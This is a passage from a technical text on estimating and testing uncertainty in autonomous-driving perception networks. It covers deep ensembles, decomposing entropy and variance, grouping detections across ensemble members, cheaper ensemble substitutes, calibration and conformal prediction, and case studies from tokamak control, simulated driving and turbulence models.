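I(y; ĉ | c) > 0

Leakage complicates the substitution test. Replacing 20.001 m with the true 20.000 m removes the hidden signal, so the car brakes too late and the correct value seems to have made the system worse. The team can check for leakage by rounding the distance to the nearest 0.1 m. If this changes the plan substantially, the planner was using more detail than it should need. Rounding confidence values is harder to interpret, because the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 may be a legitimate sign of uncertainty.

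Training can also distort the output by changing what it means. Jahncke and Betz (2025), in *MIND-Stack*, trained a network to estimate the position and heading of a small autonomous car from lidar data. A controller uses the estimate to steer the car along a set path. They then trained the network further to reduce the car's deviation from this path. They point out that the network may then report the position that makes the controller steer best, so a user can't tell whether the car is really there.

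Jahncke and Betz's remedy is to run an unaltered copy of the network in parallel. The copy estimates the true position, and the difference between this estimate and the retrained network's output shows how far the training has shifted the output's meaning. The training objective can also include a penalty for position errors, but they used this penalty in only one of their six test scenarios.

Builders can reduce leakage by training the perception network first, freezing it and only then training the planner. Training then does not push the perception network towards a private code, though the planner may still learn to use accidental patterns in its output. Rounding the values during both training and use limits how much hidden information can pass. A yes-or-no value carries at most one bit, whereas a distance between 0 and 100 m in steps of 0.1 m can carry about ten. However, rounding also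 blocks the ordinary computation that joint training relies on and discards useful confidence information. If the planner needs information about the wet road, it is better to add the road surface to the interface as a separate value, which the team can check against ground truth.

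## Computing epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble

Comparing outputs with ground truth works on recorded or simulated cases, but a moving car has no reference answer for the cyclist ahead. An ensemble gives a measure of uncertainty without one. The standard version is the *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, describe as a short recipe:

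1. Choose the number of networks, *M*. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on the full training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Run all *M* networks on the same new input and compare their outputs.

Each network should also output its own estimate of the noise. For a distance, it outputs a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*², and training minimises

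L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where *y* is the true distance. If the variance is too small, errors make the second term large. If it is too large, the first term grows. On a toy problem with 20 training points, five networks that learned only the mean gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks that also learned the variance.

An older method, *bagging*, gives each network a different random resample of the training data. A resample the same size as the original dataset contains only about 63% of its distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Adding networks helps less and less. On ImageNet, the error rate of the averaged prediction fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

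Those figures are for accuracy, and estimating the spread takes more networks. If the networks' answers follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from five of them has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance. With ten networks it is still 47%, so a small difference in spread between two inputs is weak evidence that their uncertainty differs.

### Why different starts give different answers

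Training penalises errors only on the training examples. Networks that fit the examples must give nearly the same answer where examples are plentiful, but where they are scarce, many different functions fit equally well, and the random initial weights help determine which one training reaches. Five perception networks trained on thousands of ordinary bicycles will probably give similar distances for another one. If none of the training images shows a cargo bike, one network may output the distance to the bike's front box and another the distance to its rider.

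Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared image classifiers trained from different starting weights. The networks reached similar accuracy, but their trained weights had almost nothing in common, and their predictions differed much more than those from successive stages of a single training run. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes ensemble members as reliably ending up in different "loss basins", separate regions of weight space where the training error is low.

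A toy problem shows the link between epistemic uncertainty and scarce data. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) placed 750 training points in three clusters and added noise that varied with the input. They used a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its weights with a probability distribution instead of an ensemble of separate copies. Its epistemic uncertainty was highest where points were scarce. Its total uncertainty could not be used to identify these gaps, because it also rose where the data were noisy.

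A network's answer depends on the data the team happened to collect as well as on the random start. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured both effects by also training networks on randomly reweighted versions of the data. In four classification tasks, the uncertainty due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times that due to the random start. An ordinary ensemble varies only the random start, so it leaves out roughly a sixth to a third of the combined uncertainty. The share left out was largest for a set of only 900 skin images. None of the tasks involved driving, and the supporting theory assumes that the network could represent the true relationship exactly, which is doubtful in practice.

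Neither part covers a mistake that all the networks share. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, try to reduce such mistakes by choosing the members. They trained ten networks, put five in the ensemble and took 200 images that all ten classified correctly. For each pair of networks, a verification program searched for a slight change to an image that would make both wrong. The share of images with such a change is the pair's mutual error score, *ME*. A network's uniqueness score is

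US(i) = 1 − (1/(n − 1)) Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> ME(i, j)

where *n* is the number of networks in the ensemble. The method repeatedly replaces a low-scoring member with a more distinctive one. In tests on images of digits and clothing, this could make the ensemble considerably more robust to small changes in the input. Verification becomes exponentially harder as networks grow, so it is out of reach for a full perception network. A team can do something simpler with a labelled test set by counting how often each pair of networks misses the same cyclist.

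### Does the cyclist exist?

Suppose five perception networks give the following outputs for the same image. The predicted variance is each network's estimate of the noise in its distance output.

| Network | Probability that a cyclist is there | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the average (bits) | Distance (m) | Predicted variance (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 19.8 | 0.25 |
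| 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 20.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 20.4 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 22.0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 20.7 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 20.6 | 0.30 |

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty of a set of probabilities. For possible answers *y*, it is

H(p) = −Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y) log<sub>2</sub> p(y)

For a yes-or-no question, it is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The ensemble's combined probability *p̄* is the average of the members' probabilities *p*<sub>m</sub>, so its total entropy is

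H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> p<sub>m</sub>(y) log<sub>2</sub> p̄(y)

Adding and subtracting log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>m</sub>(*y*) inside the sum splits this into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> H(p<sub>m</sub>) + (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>(p<sub>m</sub> ‖ p̄)

The first part is the networks' average entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is their average KL divergence from the combined prediction, the same divergence used in the planning metric PKL but with base-2 logarithms. This second part is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of network, and it serves as the spread. It is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities.

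For the cyclist, the total entropy at an average probability of 0.6 is 0.97 bits. The networks' mean entropy is 0.60 bits, which leaves 0.37 bits of mutual information. Network 5 accounts for 43% of that information. If all five networks had given a probability of 0.6, the total would still be 0.97 bits, but the mutual information would be zero, which would suggest an ambiguous image, such as a shape in fog.

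*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites an objection to this reading, which is that mutual information is not highest when a model has no knowledge at all.

### How far away is the cyclist?

For a quantity such as distance, variance takes the place of entropy. Treating the ensemble as an equal mixture of its members' predictions, with combined mean *μ̄*, gives a total variance of

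V<sub>total</sub> = (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> (σ<sub>m</sub>² + μ<sub>m</sub>²) − μ̄²

Since the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance of the means, this becomes

V<sub>total</sub> = (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> σ<sub>m</sub>² + (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> (μ<sub>m</sub> − μ̄)²

The first term is the average noise variance that the networks predict, and the second is the spread of their distance predictions. The five distances have a mean of 20.6 m, and their squared deviations from it are 0.64, 0.25, 0.04, 1.96 and 0.01 m². The spread is the average of these, 0.58 m². Adding the average predicted variance of 0.30 m² gives a total variance of 0.88 m², or a standard deviation of 0.94 m.

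Dividing by five makes the two terms add up exactly for these five networks. Dividing by four gives 0.725 m², an estimate of the variance among all the networks that the same training procedure could produce. A team should state which divisor it uses, because an alarm threshold set for one would be wrong for the other.

Existence and distance need separate uncertainty scores because the networks in an ensemble can agree that a cyclist is present but disagree about the cyclist's distance. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018), an early study of uncertainty in lidar-based vehicle detection, computed entropy and mutual information for the class of each detected vehicle, and total variance for the position and size of its bounding box.

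### Matching objects across the ensemble

The table is based on the assumption that the five outputs describe the same cyclist. In practice, each network produces its own object list in its own order, so the team has to work out which entries refer to the same object. Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) showed in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* that a poor choice of grouping method can weaken the detector and make its uncertainty estimates unreliable.

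A common method goes through the detections one at a time, adding each to an existing group if the boxes overlap enough and have the same class, and otherwise starting a new group. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that this procedure produced better uncertainty values than the Hungarian algorithm. Grouping is harder in crowded scenes, because the boxes of two neighbouring cyclists may overlap as much as two networks' boxes for the same cyclist.

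Strict grouping can remove the disagreement that the team wants to measure. Suppose the five boxes for the cyclist are 1.8 m long and differ only in distance. The box at 22.0 m has an intersection over union of 0.16 with its nearest neighbour, at 20.7 m. If the limit is 0.3, it forms its own group, and the variance falls from 0.58 m² for all five boxes to 0.11 m² for the other four. Requiring the same class has a similar effect, since a box labelled pedestrian instead of cyclist is excluded from the group. It is safer to group boxes by the distance between their centres, with a generous limit, and compare the classes afterwards.

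A similar problem arises when a network does not report an object. With a detection threshold of 0.4, networks 4 and 5 would leave the cyclist off their lists. The remaining distances are 19.8, 20.1 and 20.4 m, with a variance of only 0.06 m², so the ensemble would seem to agree almost perfectly even though two of its five members had not reported the cyclist.

The best remedy is to store candidates below the threshold, which preserves the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If only the final lists exist, the team can count a missing report as a probability of zero, but this raises the mutual information from 0.37 to 0.67 bits because it replaces two uncertain predictions with certain ones. For distance, the team should compute the spread from the available values, without inventing any for the networks that gave none, and report next to it that only three of five networks found the object.

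### Occupancy grids and predicted paths

An occupancy grid needs no matching, because each cell covers the same patch of road for every network. The team computes the mutual information for each cell and can draw the result as a map. Averaging over the whole grid would hide the uncertainty about the cyclist. If eight cells have a mutual information of 0.37 bits and the other 39,992 have none, the average is 0.00007 bits. The maximum or the sum over the cells near the planned path is more useful.

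Comparing networks cell by cell also ignores the connection between neighbouring values. If two networks place the same cyclist half a metre apart, the grid shows disagreement about whether several cells are occupied, although both networks detect one cyclist. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) points out that a system may need uncertainty for whole objects even when its network works on single pixels. For a grid, the team can join neighbouring occupied cells into objects and compare the objects' positions across the networks.

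Predicted paths raise a different problem, because a cyclist may have more than one reasonable option. Suppose that in two seconds the cyclist will be either 2.0 m to the right of the car's line after riding straight on, or 1.0 m to the left after turning across the road. If every network gives both options a probability of 50%, the pooled paths have a sideways variance of 2.25 m², none of which comes from disagreement between the networks. But if each network outputs only its most likely path, small differences in probability could lead three networks to output the straight path and two to output the turn. The variance between the networks would then be 2.16 m², which would look like epistemic uncertainty even though both options are valid.

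The team can avoid this by keeping all of each network's paths and sorting them into groups, such as "straight on" and "turn across the road". It then adds up the probabilities in each group for each network and computes the mutual information between the networks. Within each group, it computes the variance of the networks' average positions. The mutual information shows whether the networks disagree about what the cyclist will do, and the variance shows whether they disagree about the exact route. The number of groups affects the result, so the team should fix it before testing.

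The variance of the means can also miss disagreement between networks. Suppose half of the networks give 50% to each of the two options above, while the other half give 100% to the cyclist being 0.5 m to the right. Every network then has a mean of 0.5 m, so the variance of the means is zero, even though the two halves' predictions don't overlap. With these three positions as the possible answers, the mutual information is 1 bit. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends mutual information for such cases because it depends on the full shape of each prediction. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two measures roughly correspond when each prediction is close to a normal distribution and the noise is about constant.

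### Which part of the system to copy

A team can train several copies of the whole system, of one element or of only an element's last layers, and the choice determines which uncertainty the spread in their outputs covers. Copies of the whole driving system plan different paths because of the combined variation in perception, prediction and planning. If only the perception network is copied, any difference in the object lists comes from perception, which is usually what an interface check needs. The retinal system described earlier had five copies of its first network for the same purpose. If copies of the prediction network all receive the same object list, the spread in their outputs does not reflect errors in that list.

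Copying only the last layers takes the least computation, and *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* notes that driving research usually models epistemic uncertainty in the detection head, the final part that outputs boxes and classes. But all the heads use the same features. If the earlier layers have lost the information about a half-hidden cyclist, no head can recover it, and all of them may predict a clear road.

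Computing time matters because a delay uses up the error budget. Suppose the perception network takes 40 ms, including 4 ms for its last layers. The car travels at 10 m/s, and the budget for position error was 1.67 m.

| What the team copies five times | Time if run one after another | Position error still allowed | What the copies share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one network) | 40 ms | 1.67 m | Not applicable |
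| Last layers | 56 ms | 1.51 m | Features, training data and design |
| Whole perception network | 200 ms | 0.07 m | Training data and design |

Running the five full networks in parallel would avoid most of the delay but need about five times the computing hardware. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) conclude in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from separately trained members that cover the full network.

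At a latent interface, the seventeenth feature in one network need not correspond to the seventeenth in another, so the variance of the raw feature values across the ensemble is not meaningful. The team must instead compare the networks at a physical output, such as the position each one's readout gives. Fitting five readouts to a single network would capture only the readout's uncertainty, because the network that produces the features stays the same.

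### Cheaper substitutes

*Monte Carlo dropout* (MC dropout) gets several answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. If engineers leave it on during use and run the same image repeatedly, the answers vary. They need to train and store only one network, but five answers still take five runs. Fort and colleagues found that networks obtained this way make predictions similar to the original network's, so the method covers fewer alternatives than training networks from separate starting points.

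*BatchEnsemble* shares most of the weights between members. For each layer, member *m* uses

W<sub>m</sub> = W ∘ (r<sub>m</sub> s<sub>m</sub><sup>⊤</sup>)

where *W* is the shared weight matrix, *r*<sub>m</sub> and *s*<sub>m</sub> are two short lists of numbers belonging to that member, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights and needs only 2,000 more for each member. Five members thus take 1.01 million numbers instead of five million. The saving is mainly in memory, since the computer still has to calculate each member's output, though it can process them together. The shared matrix also restricts how different the members can become.

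*Packed-Ensembles* instead divides one network into several narrower ones that run together in a single pass. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so four networks of half the width have about as many weights as the original. The members share no weights within the packed layers, but each has less capacity than a full network, which may reduce its accuracy on difficult objects.

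Some recent methods use parts that a detector already has. Many current detectors start from a set of *object queries*, learned vectors that are each used to find one object in the image features. The training method Group DETR uses several sets of queries to speed up learning and then discards all but one. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović et al., 2026) keeps all the sets. Each set produces a complete list of objects, and a mask prevents the sets from exchanging information, so one pass gives several lists to compare. The sets had similar accuracy on Cityscapes. The method performed about as well as MC dropout, and a combination of the two beat deep ensembles on several measures with much less computation. All sets still use the same image features and the same decoder, so an error in either can affect every list.

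*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses no ensemble members. It stores the query vectors of correctly detected objects from the training set and models how these vectors are distributed. During driving, a vector in a sparsely populated region indicates an unfamiliar object, and the system adjusts the object's confidence and position uncertainty. This measures how unusual an object's query vector is for one network, whereas an ensemble measures whether networks trained in the same way give different answers. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several methods of this kind among the best at recognising unfamiliar inputs, even though they take little compute.

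### Why 128 samples from one model are not an ensemble

A *generative model* can produce many different outputs for one input, and these are sometimes treated as an ensemble. *Using Diffusion Ensembles to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, a driving system whose planner is a diffusion model. The planner refines random noise step by step into a path, so 128 different noise samples give 128 candidate paths. On one graphics processor, producing all 128 was only about 2% slower than producing one.

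However, all 128 paths come from the same weights, so *M* is 1 in the variance formula and the second term is zero no matter how much the paths differ. Their differences show how uncertain this one model's prediction is, for example because another driver might stop or continue. More samples describe that prediction more precisely, but they cannot show what a second model trained from a different initialization would predict. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that EnDfuser cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

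The variation is still useful. Wintel and colleagues added a rule that the car brakes when the variance of the planned speeds exceeds 1.5. In CARLA, the driving score rose from 69.6 to 70.1, while the share of the route completed fell from 92% to 90.4%. They evaluated each version only three times, so the higher score may be due to chance. They also inspected the 100 moments with the highest variance. Most involved other traffic, but 28 had no visible cause.

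In one collision that shows the limitation, EnDfuser changed lanes during a right turn and hit a vehicle beside it, but the variance did not rise beforehand. Wintel and colleagues assume that the training data contained too few such situations, in which case epistemic uncertainty should have been high. To measure it, a team could train five EnDfusers from different initial weights and draw 128 paths from each. Variation within each set would count as aleatoric uncertainty, and systematic differences between the five sets as epistemic. This would take about as much computation as any other ensemble of five.

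### Passing the spread to the next element

If the perception network sends only the average distance of 20.6 m, the planner can't distinguish a well-known position from a doubtful one. Sicking and colleagues describe several ways to pass uncertainty along a chain of models. An element can attach its uncertainty to its output, and the next element can take it into account. If the next element is a finished product that doesn't accept this input, the uncertainty can bypass it and go to the element after that, perhaps with an extra margin for the skipped element. The scheme is conceptual, and they do not measure whether it improves the final result.

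The simplest message contains the distance, the predicted noise variance of 0.30 m² and the ensemble variance of 0.58 m². A cautious planner could add the variances, subtract two standard deviations from the distance and treat the cyclist as 18.7 m away. It should receive the two variances separately, because they behave differently when images are averaged. If a tracker averages ten images and treats all errors as independent, its estimated variance falls from 0.88 to 0.09 m². But networks that misjudge a cargo bike in one image will probably misjudge it in the next nine. If averaging reduces only the noise, the variance is still 0.03 + 0.58 = 0.61 m².

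A variance also describes two separate possibilities poorly. If three networks predict that the cyclist will be 2.0 m to the right and two predict 1.0 m to the left, the average is 0.8 m to the right, a position that none of the networks predicted. The message should contain both positions and their probabilities.

Alternatively, the system can run the next element once for each member's output. Five object lists then produce five forecasts, and their differences show how much the perception networks' disagreement matters further on. This also preserves relationships that separate variances lose. If the prediction network assumes constant speed, the distance after two seconds is *d* + 2*v*, and its variance is

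Var(d + 2v) = Var(d) + 4 Var(v) + 4 Cov(d, v)

If the variance is 0.58 m² in distance and 0.09 m²/s² in speed, and the two are uncorrelated, the forecast variance is 0.94 m². If the networks that place the cyclist farther away also report a lower speed, the covariance is negative and the forecasts differ less. The calculation requires five runs of the prediction network, or 25 if the team also has five versions of that network and wants every combination.

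A neural planner must be trained to use uncertainty values. Sicking and colleagues note that few real datasets contain inputs with uncertainty attached, so the development team usually has to generate them by running its own ensemble. The team should use recordings that were not in the ensemble's training data. The members' predictions tend to differ less on training data than they will on the road, so the planner would learn from spreads that are too small.

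## Testing whether ensemble spread predicts error

A planner that slows down whenever the spread is large is safer only if large spreads tend to accompany large errors. To check this, the team runs the ensemble on labelled cases that were not used to train any of its members, and compares the spread with the error in each case. The team needs to test both whether the spread ranks the cases correctly by risk and whether its size in metres is right. A spread that ranks the cases correctly may still be too small, and one that is the right size on average may do little to distinguish the dangerous cases.

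### Checking the signal itself

A team can find some faults without labelled data. Sicking and colleagues recommend starting with technical tests, such as checking that the format used to pass uncertainty from one element to the next has a suitable range and resolution. A field that stores whole metres would round a spread of 0.4 m down to zero. The system should also reject negative variances and flag values close to zero, which could mean that someone has loaded the same network five times. For random sampling methods such as MC dropout, the team should fix the random seed so that tests can be repeated exactly.

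The next step is to check whether the spread changes as expected with the input. Adding noise or blur to an image should usually raise the total uncertainty. In a scene that changes slowly, the uncertainty should change slowly too. If the spread jumps between two nearly identical images, the cause may be an error in matching the cyclist across the five object lists.

### Does a larger spread mean a larger error?

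Suppose the team has ten encounters with cyclists. For each one, the table gives the ensemble's spread (the standard deviation of its distance predictions) and the error of its average prediction. An error above the 1.67 m budget counts as a failure.

| Encounter | Spread (m) | Error (m) | Error divided by spread | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | No |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | No |
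| C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.00 | Yes |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | No |
| E | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | No |
| F | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.29 | No |
| G | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | No |
| H | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.80 | Yes |
| I | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 | No |
| J | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.60 | Yes |

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well the order by spread agrees with the order by error. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between a case's two ranks and there are *n* cases without ties, it is

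ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d<sub>i</sub>²/(n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relationship. Here the squared differences add up to 56, so ρ is 0.66. Without encounter C, in which the networks agree on a wrong distance, ρ would be 0.90. In a test of 1,000 encounters, a few cases like C would hardly change ρ, so a high correlation doesn't rule out dangerous errors.

AUROC measures how well the spread separates failures from sound cases. Pairing each of the three failures with each of the seven sound cases gives 21 pairs. The failure has the larger spread in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/21 = 0.71. An alarm threshold of 1.0 m would catch H and J with one false alarm. To catch C as well, the team would have to lower the threshold to 0.4 m, which would cause false alarms in five of the seven sound cases.

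The team can also remove the most uncertain cases and measure the error that remains. This imitates a system that switches to a fallback, such as braking, in doubtful cases. The average error over all ten encounters is 0.96 m. Removing the three with the largest spread lowers it to 0.66 m. Removing three at random would leave it at 0.96 m on average, and removing the three with the largest errors would lower it to 0.49 m. The difference between 0.66 and 0.49 m is the *sparsification error* for three removed cases. Repeating the calculation for every number of removed cases gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how far ranking the cases by spread falls short of ranking them by actual error.

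### Are the stated intervals wide enough?

A planner that keeps a margin of two standard deviations relies on the size of the spread as well as on how it ranks the cases. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true value lies within the predicted interval. If errors follow a normal distribution and the networks predict negligible noise, a 90% interval extends 1.645 spreads to either side of the prediction. In the table, the true values for C and H fall outside this interval, so the coverage is 80%. Ten cases are too few to show that the intervals are too narrow, because correct 90% intervals would cover eight or fewer of the ten about a quarter of the time.

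The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the absolute difference between stated and actual coverage over several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%. Sicking and colleagues point out that even a constant uncertainty that ignores the input can achieve a low ECE over a whole dataset. For example, an interval of the same width for every cyclist could cover 90% of them without flagging any prediction as unreliable. They therefore advise calculating ECE separately for safety-critical scenes, so that overestimated uncertainty elsewhere cannot offset underestimated uncertainty in those scenes.

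Another common measure is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), the training objective from the previous section averaged over the test cases. Lower values are better. The NLL depends on both the error and the stated uncertainty, and it rises sharply when a large error comes with a small stated uncertainty. Encounter C contributes 11.6, but would contribute only 1.2 if the spread had been 2.0 m. Because a few extreme cases can strongly affect the average, the team should look at them individually.

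### Correcting the width

If the intervals are consistently too narrow, the team can multiply every spread *s*<sub>i</sub> by one factor, fitted to the errors *e*<sub>i</sub> in a separate set of labelled cases:

k = √( (1/n) Σ (e<sub>i</sub>/s<sub>i</sub>)² )

For the ten encounters, *k* is 1.89. The 90% interval grows from 1.645 to 3.10 spreads and now covers nine of the ten. But most of the correction comes from the shared mistake in C, which nearly doubles the interval for every cyclist. Without C, *k* would be 1.08.

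*Conformal prediction* sets the width by counting and doesn't assume normally distributed errors. The team sorts the ratios of error to spread from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1 − *α*, it takes the ratio *q* at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus *q* times its spread. With 99 encounters and a target of 90%, *q* is the 90th smallest ratio. With only the ten above, it is the largest, 5.0. Encounter J would then have an interval of ±7.5 m, which is too wide to help a planner.

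This works because, if the new case comes from the same conditions as the others, its ratio is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks when all the ratios are sorted, so it is no larger than *q* with probability at least 1 − *α*. The formal assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the cases would not change their joint probability. Successive frames of one cyclist violate this assumption when the next case will be a different cyclist, so the team should use one value per encounter.

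The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 10% of cyclists ride cargo bikes, intervals that cover 95% of ordinary bicycles and 45% of cargo bikes still reach 90% overall. Under a distribution shift, even the average guarantee is lost. Sicking and colleagues caution that the benefit of recalibration may not carry over to data unlike the training data, which is where the car most needs the warning.

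Multiplying every spread by the same number also leaves their order unchanged, so Spearman's correlation, AUROC and the sparsification error stay the same, and C remains the third least suspicious case.

### A plasma controller and a simulated car

In a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, a tall plasma can drift up or down into the wall. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict how fast this drift grows. The network takes 35 ms per case on one processor core, while the physics program that supplied the reference answers takes about three minutes. The data came from experiments on the Alcator C-Mod tokamak and simulations of the SPARC tokamak.

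The ensemble consisted of five copies of the network trained from different random seeds. Its spread rose with a case's distance from the centre of the training data, a measure of unfamiliarity, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. To test whether spread also predicts error, Kumar and colleagues divided the test cases into four groups by spread. The average error rose from each group to the next, from 3.1 per second in the group with the lowest spread to 18.3 per second in the group with the highest.

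In another experiment, they trained only on C-Mod and tested on SPARC cases within a similar range of conditions. The average spread was 24.3 per second, compared with 7.6 after training on both devices, and the average error was 18.7, compared with 8.1. The ensemble flagged 67% of cases as unfamiliar, compared with 12%, which was a clear warning that the network was being used on a device absent from its training data.

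This is good evidence that spread can carry useful information, but the true growth rates range from 5 to 1,200 per second, and both errors and spreads may simply be larger when the growth rate is large. Comparing spread with the predicted growth rate as predictors of error would show whether spread adds any information. Kumar and colleagues also say that AUROC or the error remaining at different removal rates would be needed before deployment to show how many dangerous cases the ensemble catches.

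The intervals became less reliable as the cases became less familiar:

| Test cases | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| SPARC | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| SPARC, very tall plasma or high relative pressure | 81.4% | 88.7% |

A single correction factor fitted on C-Mod would not have solved this. The C-Mod intervals were already almost right, so the factor would have been close to one and the value in the last row would have stayed near 81%.

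*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether uncertainty could predict that a simulated car would leave the road. The car used DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. The test contained 265 failures, some caused by snow, fog, rain or darkness and others by faults deliberately introduced in the network's training. Each monitor's alarm threshold was set using drives in normal sunny weather, and the alarm had to come one to three seconds before a failure.

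The table gives averages over all conditions and warning times. The score *F*<sub>3</sub> = 10*PR*/(9*P* + *R*) combines precision *P* and recall *R*, with more weight on recall.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| MC dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| Autoencoder | 60% | 79% | 75% |

The autoencoder is a separate network trained to reproduce normal camera images, and a poor reproduction suggests an unfamiliar image. The ensemble of five networks detected every failure one second before it happened and 84% of failures three seconds before. MC dropout detected almost as many failures as the ensembles, but most of its alarms were false, and it took 13.6 ms per image compared with 2.5 ms for the ensemble of five.

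With ensembles of five networks, 22% of the alarms were false on average, and 58% were false in the most extreme weather, although the abstract says ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms". Grewal and colleagues also chose the best configurations and thresholds using the same failures they report results on, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. The ranking of ensembles above MC dropout is more convincing, because both methods were tuned this way and the difference in precision is large. DAVE-2 has no internal object list, so the experiment can't show whether spread would reveal a misplaced cyclist at an interface.

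### When networks agreed and were wrong

Turbulence models are a useful test because researchers can train them on a known formula and then calculate the error anywhere. Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained 40 small networks this way. Even within the range of the training data, the ensemble was overconfident in places. At one point, the error was 0.018, three times the standard deviation of 0.006, which should be very rare if the spread is right. They attribute the overconfidence to a lack of diversity among the functions the networks learned.

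In a follow-up, *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) tested an ensemble on unfamiliar inputs. They divided the input range into two regions, trained on one and tested on both, then swapped the regions and repeated the test. The ensemble's overall error was 80 to 90 times as large as after training on the full range. Its spread also increased in the withheld regions, but it was still overconfident in the withheld region in the first test and at the border of the training data in the second. A simulation program that switched to a conventional turbulence model only when the spread was large could therefore still use some of the bad predictions.

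The same experiments also provide evidence in favor of ensembles. Although the ensemble was not reliable at every point, it had the best NLL of the five methods in both tests, ahead of MC dropout and *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method whose uncertainty depends on distance to the training points. In the second test, the largest errors were not at the points farthest from the training data, and the ensemble's spread matched this pattern better than the other methods' uncertainty did.

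Choosing networks by their agreement can also be misleading. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. They formed all 560 possible groups of three and used variance to measure how much the networks in each group disagreed on 10,000 random inputs from outside the training range. The group with the lowest variance still contained a network they knew performed badly on such inputs.

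Amir and colleagues had better results with a verification program, which searches for the largest disagreement between two networks over a range of inputs. Removing the networks that disagreed most left only good ones. Random samples can miss rare disagreements. If two networks differ on 0.01% of inputs, 10,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing all of those inputs. Averaging the variance can also hide a few large differences among many small ones.

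This experiment tests whether agreement identifies good networks, not whether spread identifies bad predictions. Only one of the 560 groups had the lowest variance, and the broader pattern was more favourable to ensembles. Among the networks that the procedure eliminated, pairs of good ones disagreed 21% to 63% less than pairs of bad ones across five tasks, so agreement is evidence that networks are right, though it doesn't guarantee it.

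### Why networks share mistakes

Suppose network *m* predicts the distance *μ*<sub>m</sub> = *y* + *b* + *δ*<sub>m</sub>, where *y* is the truth, *b* an error that all the networks share and *δ*<sub>m</sub> an independent error of that network, with mean zero and variance *v*. The expected squared error of the average of *M* networks is

b² + v/M

The spread estimates only *v*. If all five networks place a cargo bike about 3.0 m too far away and differ by about 0.1 m, the spread indicates near certainty. Adding networks reduces *v*/*M* but leaves the shared error at 3.0 m.

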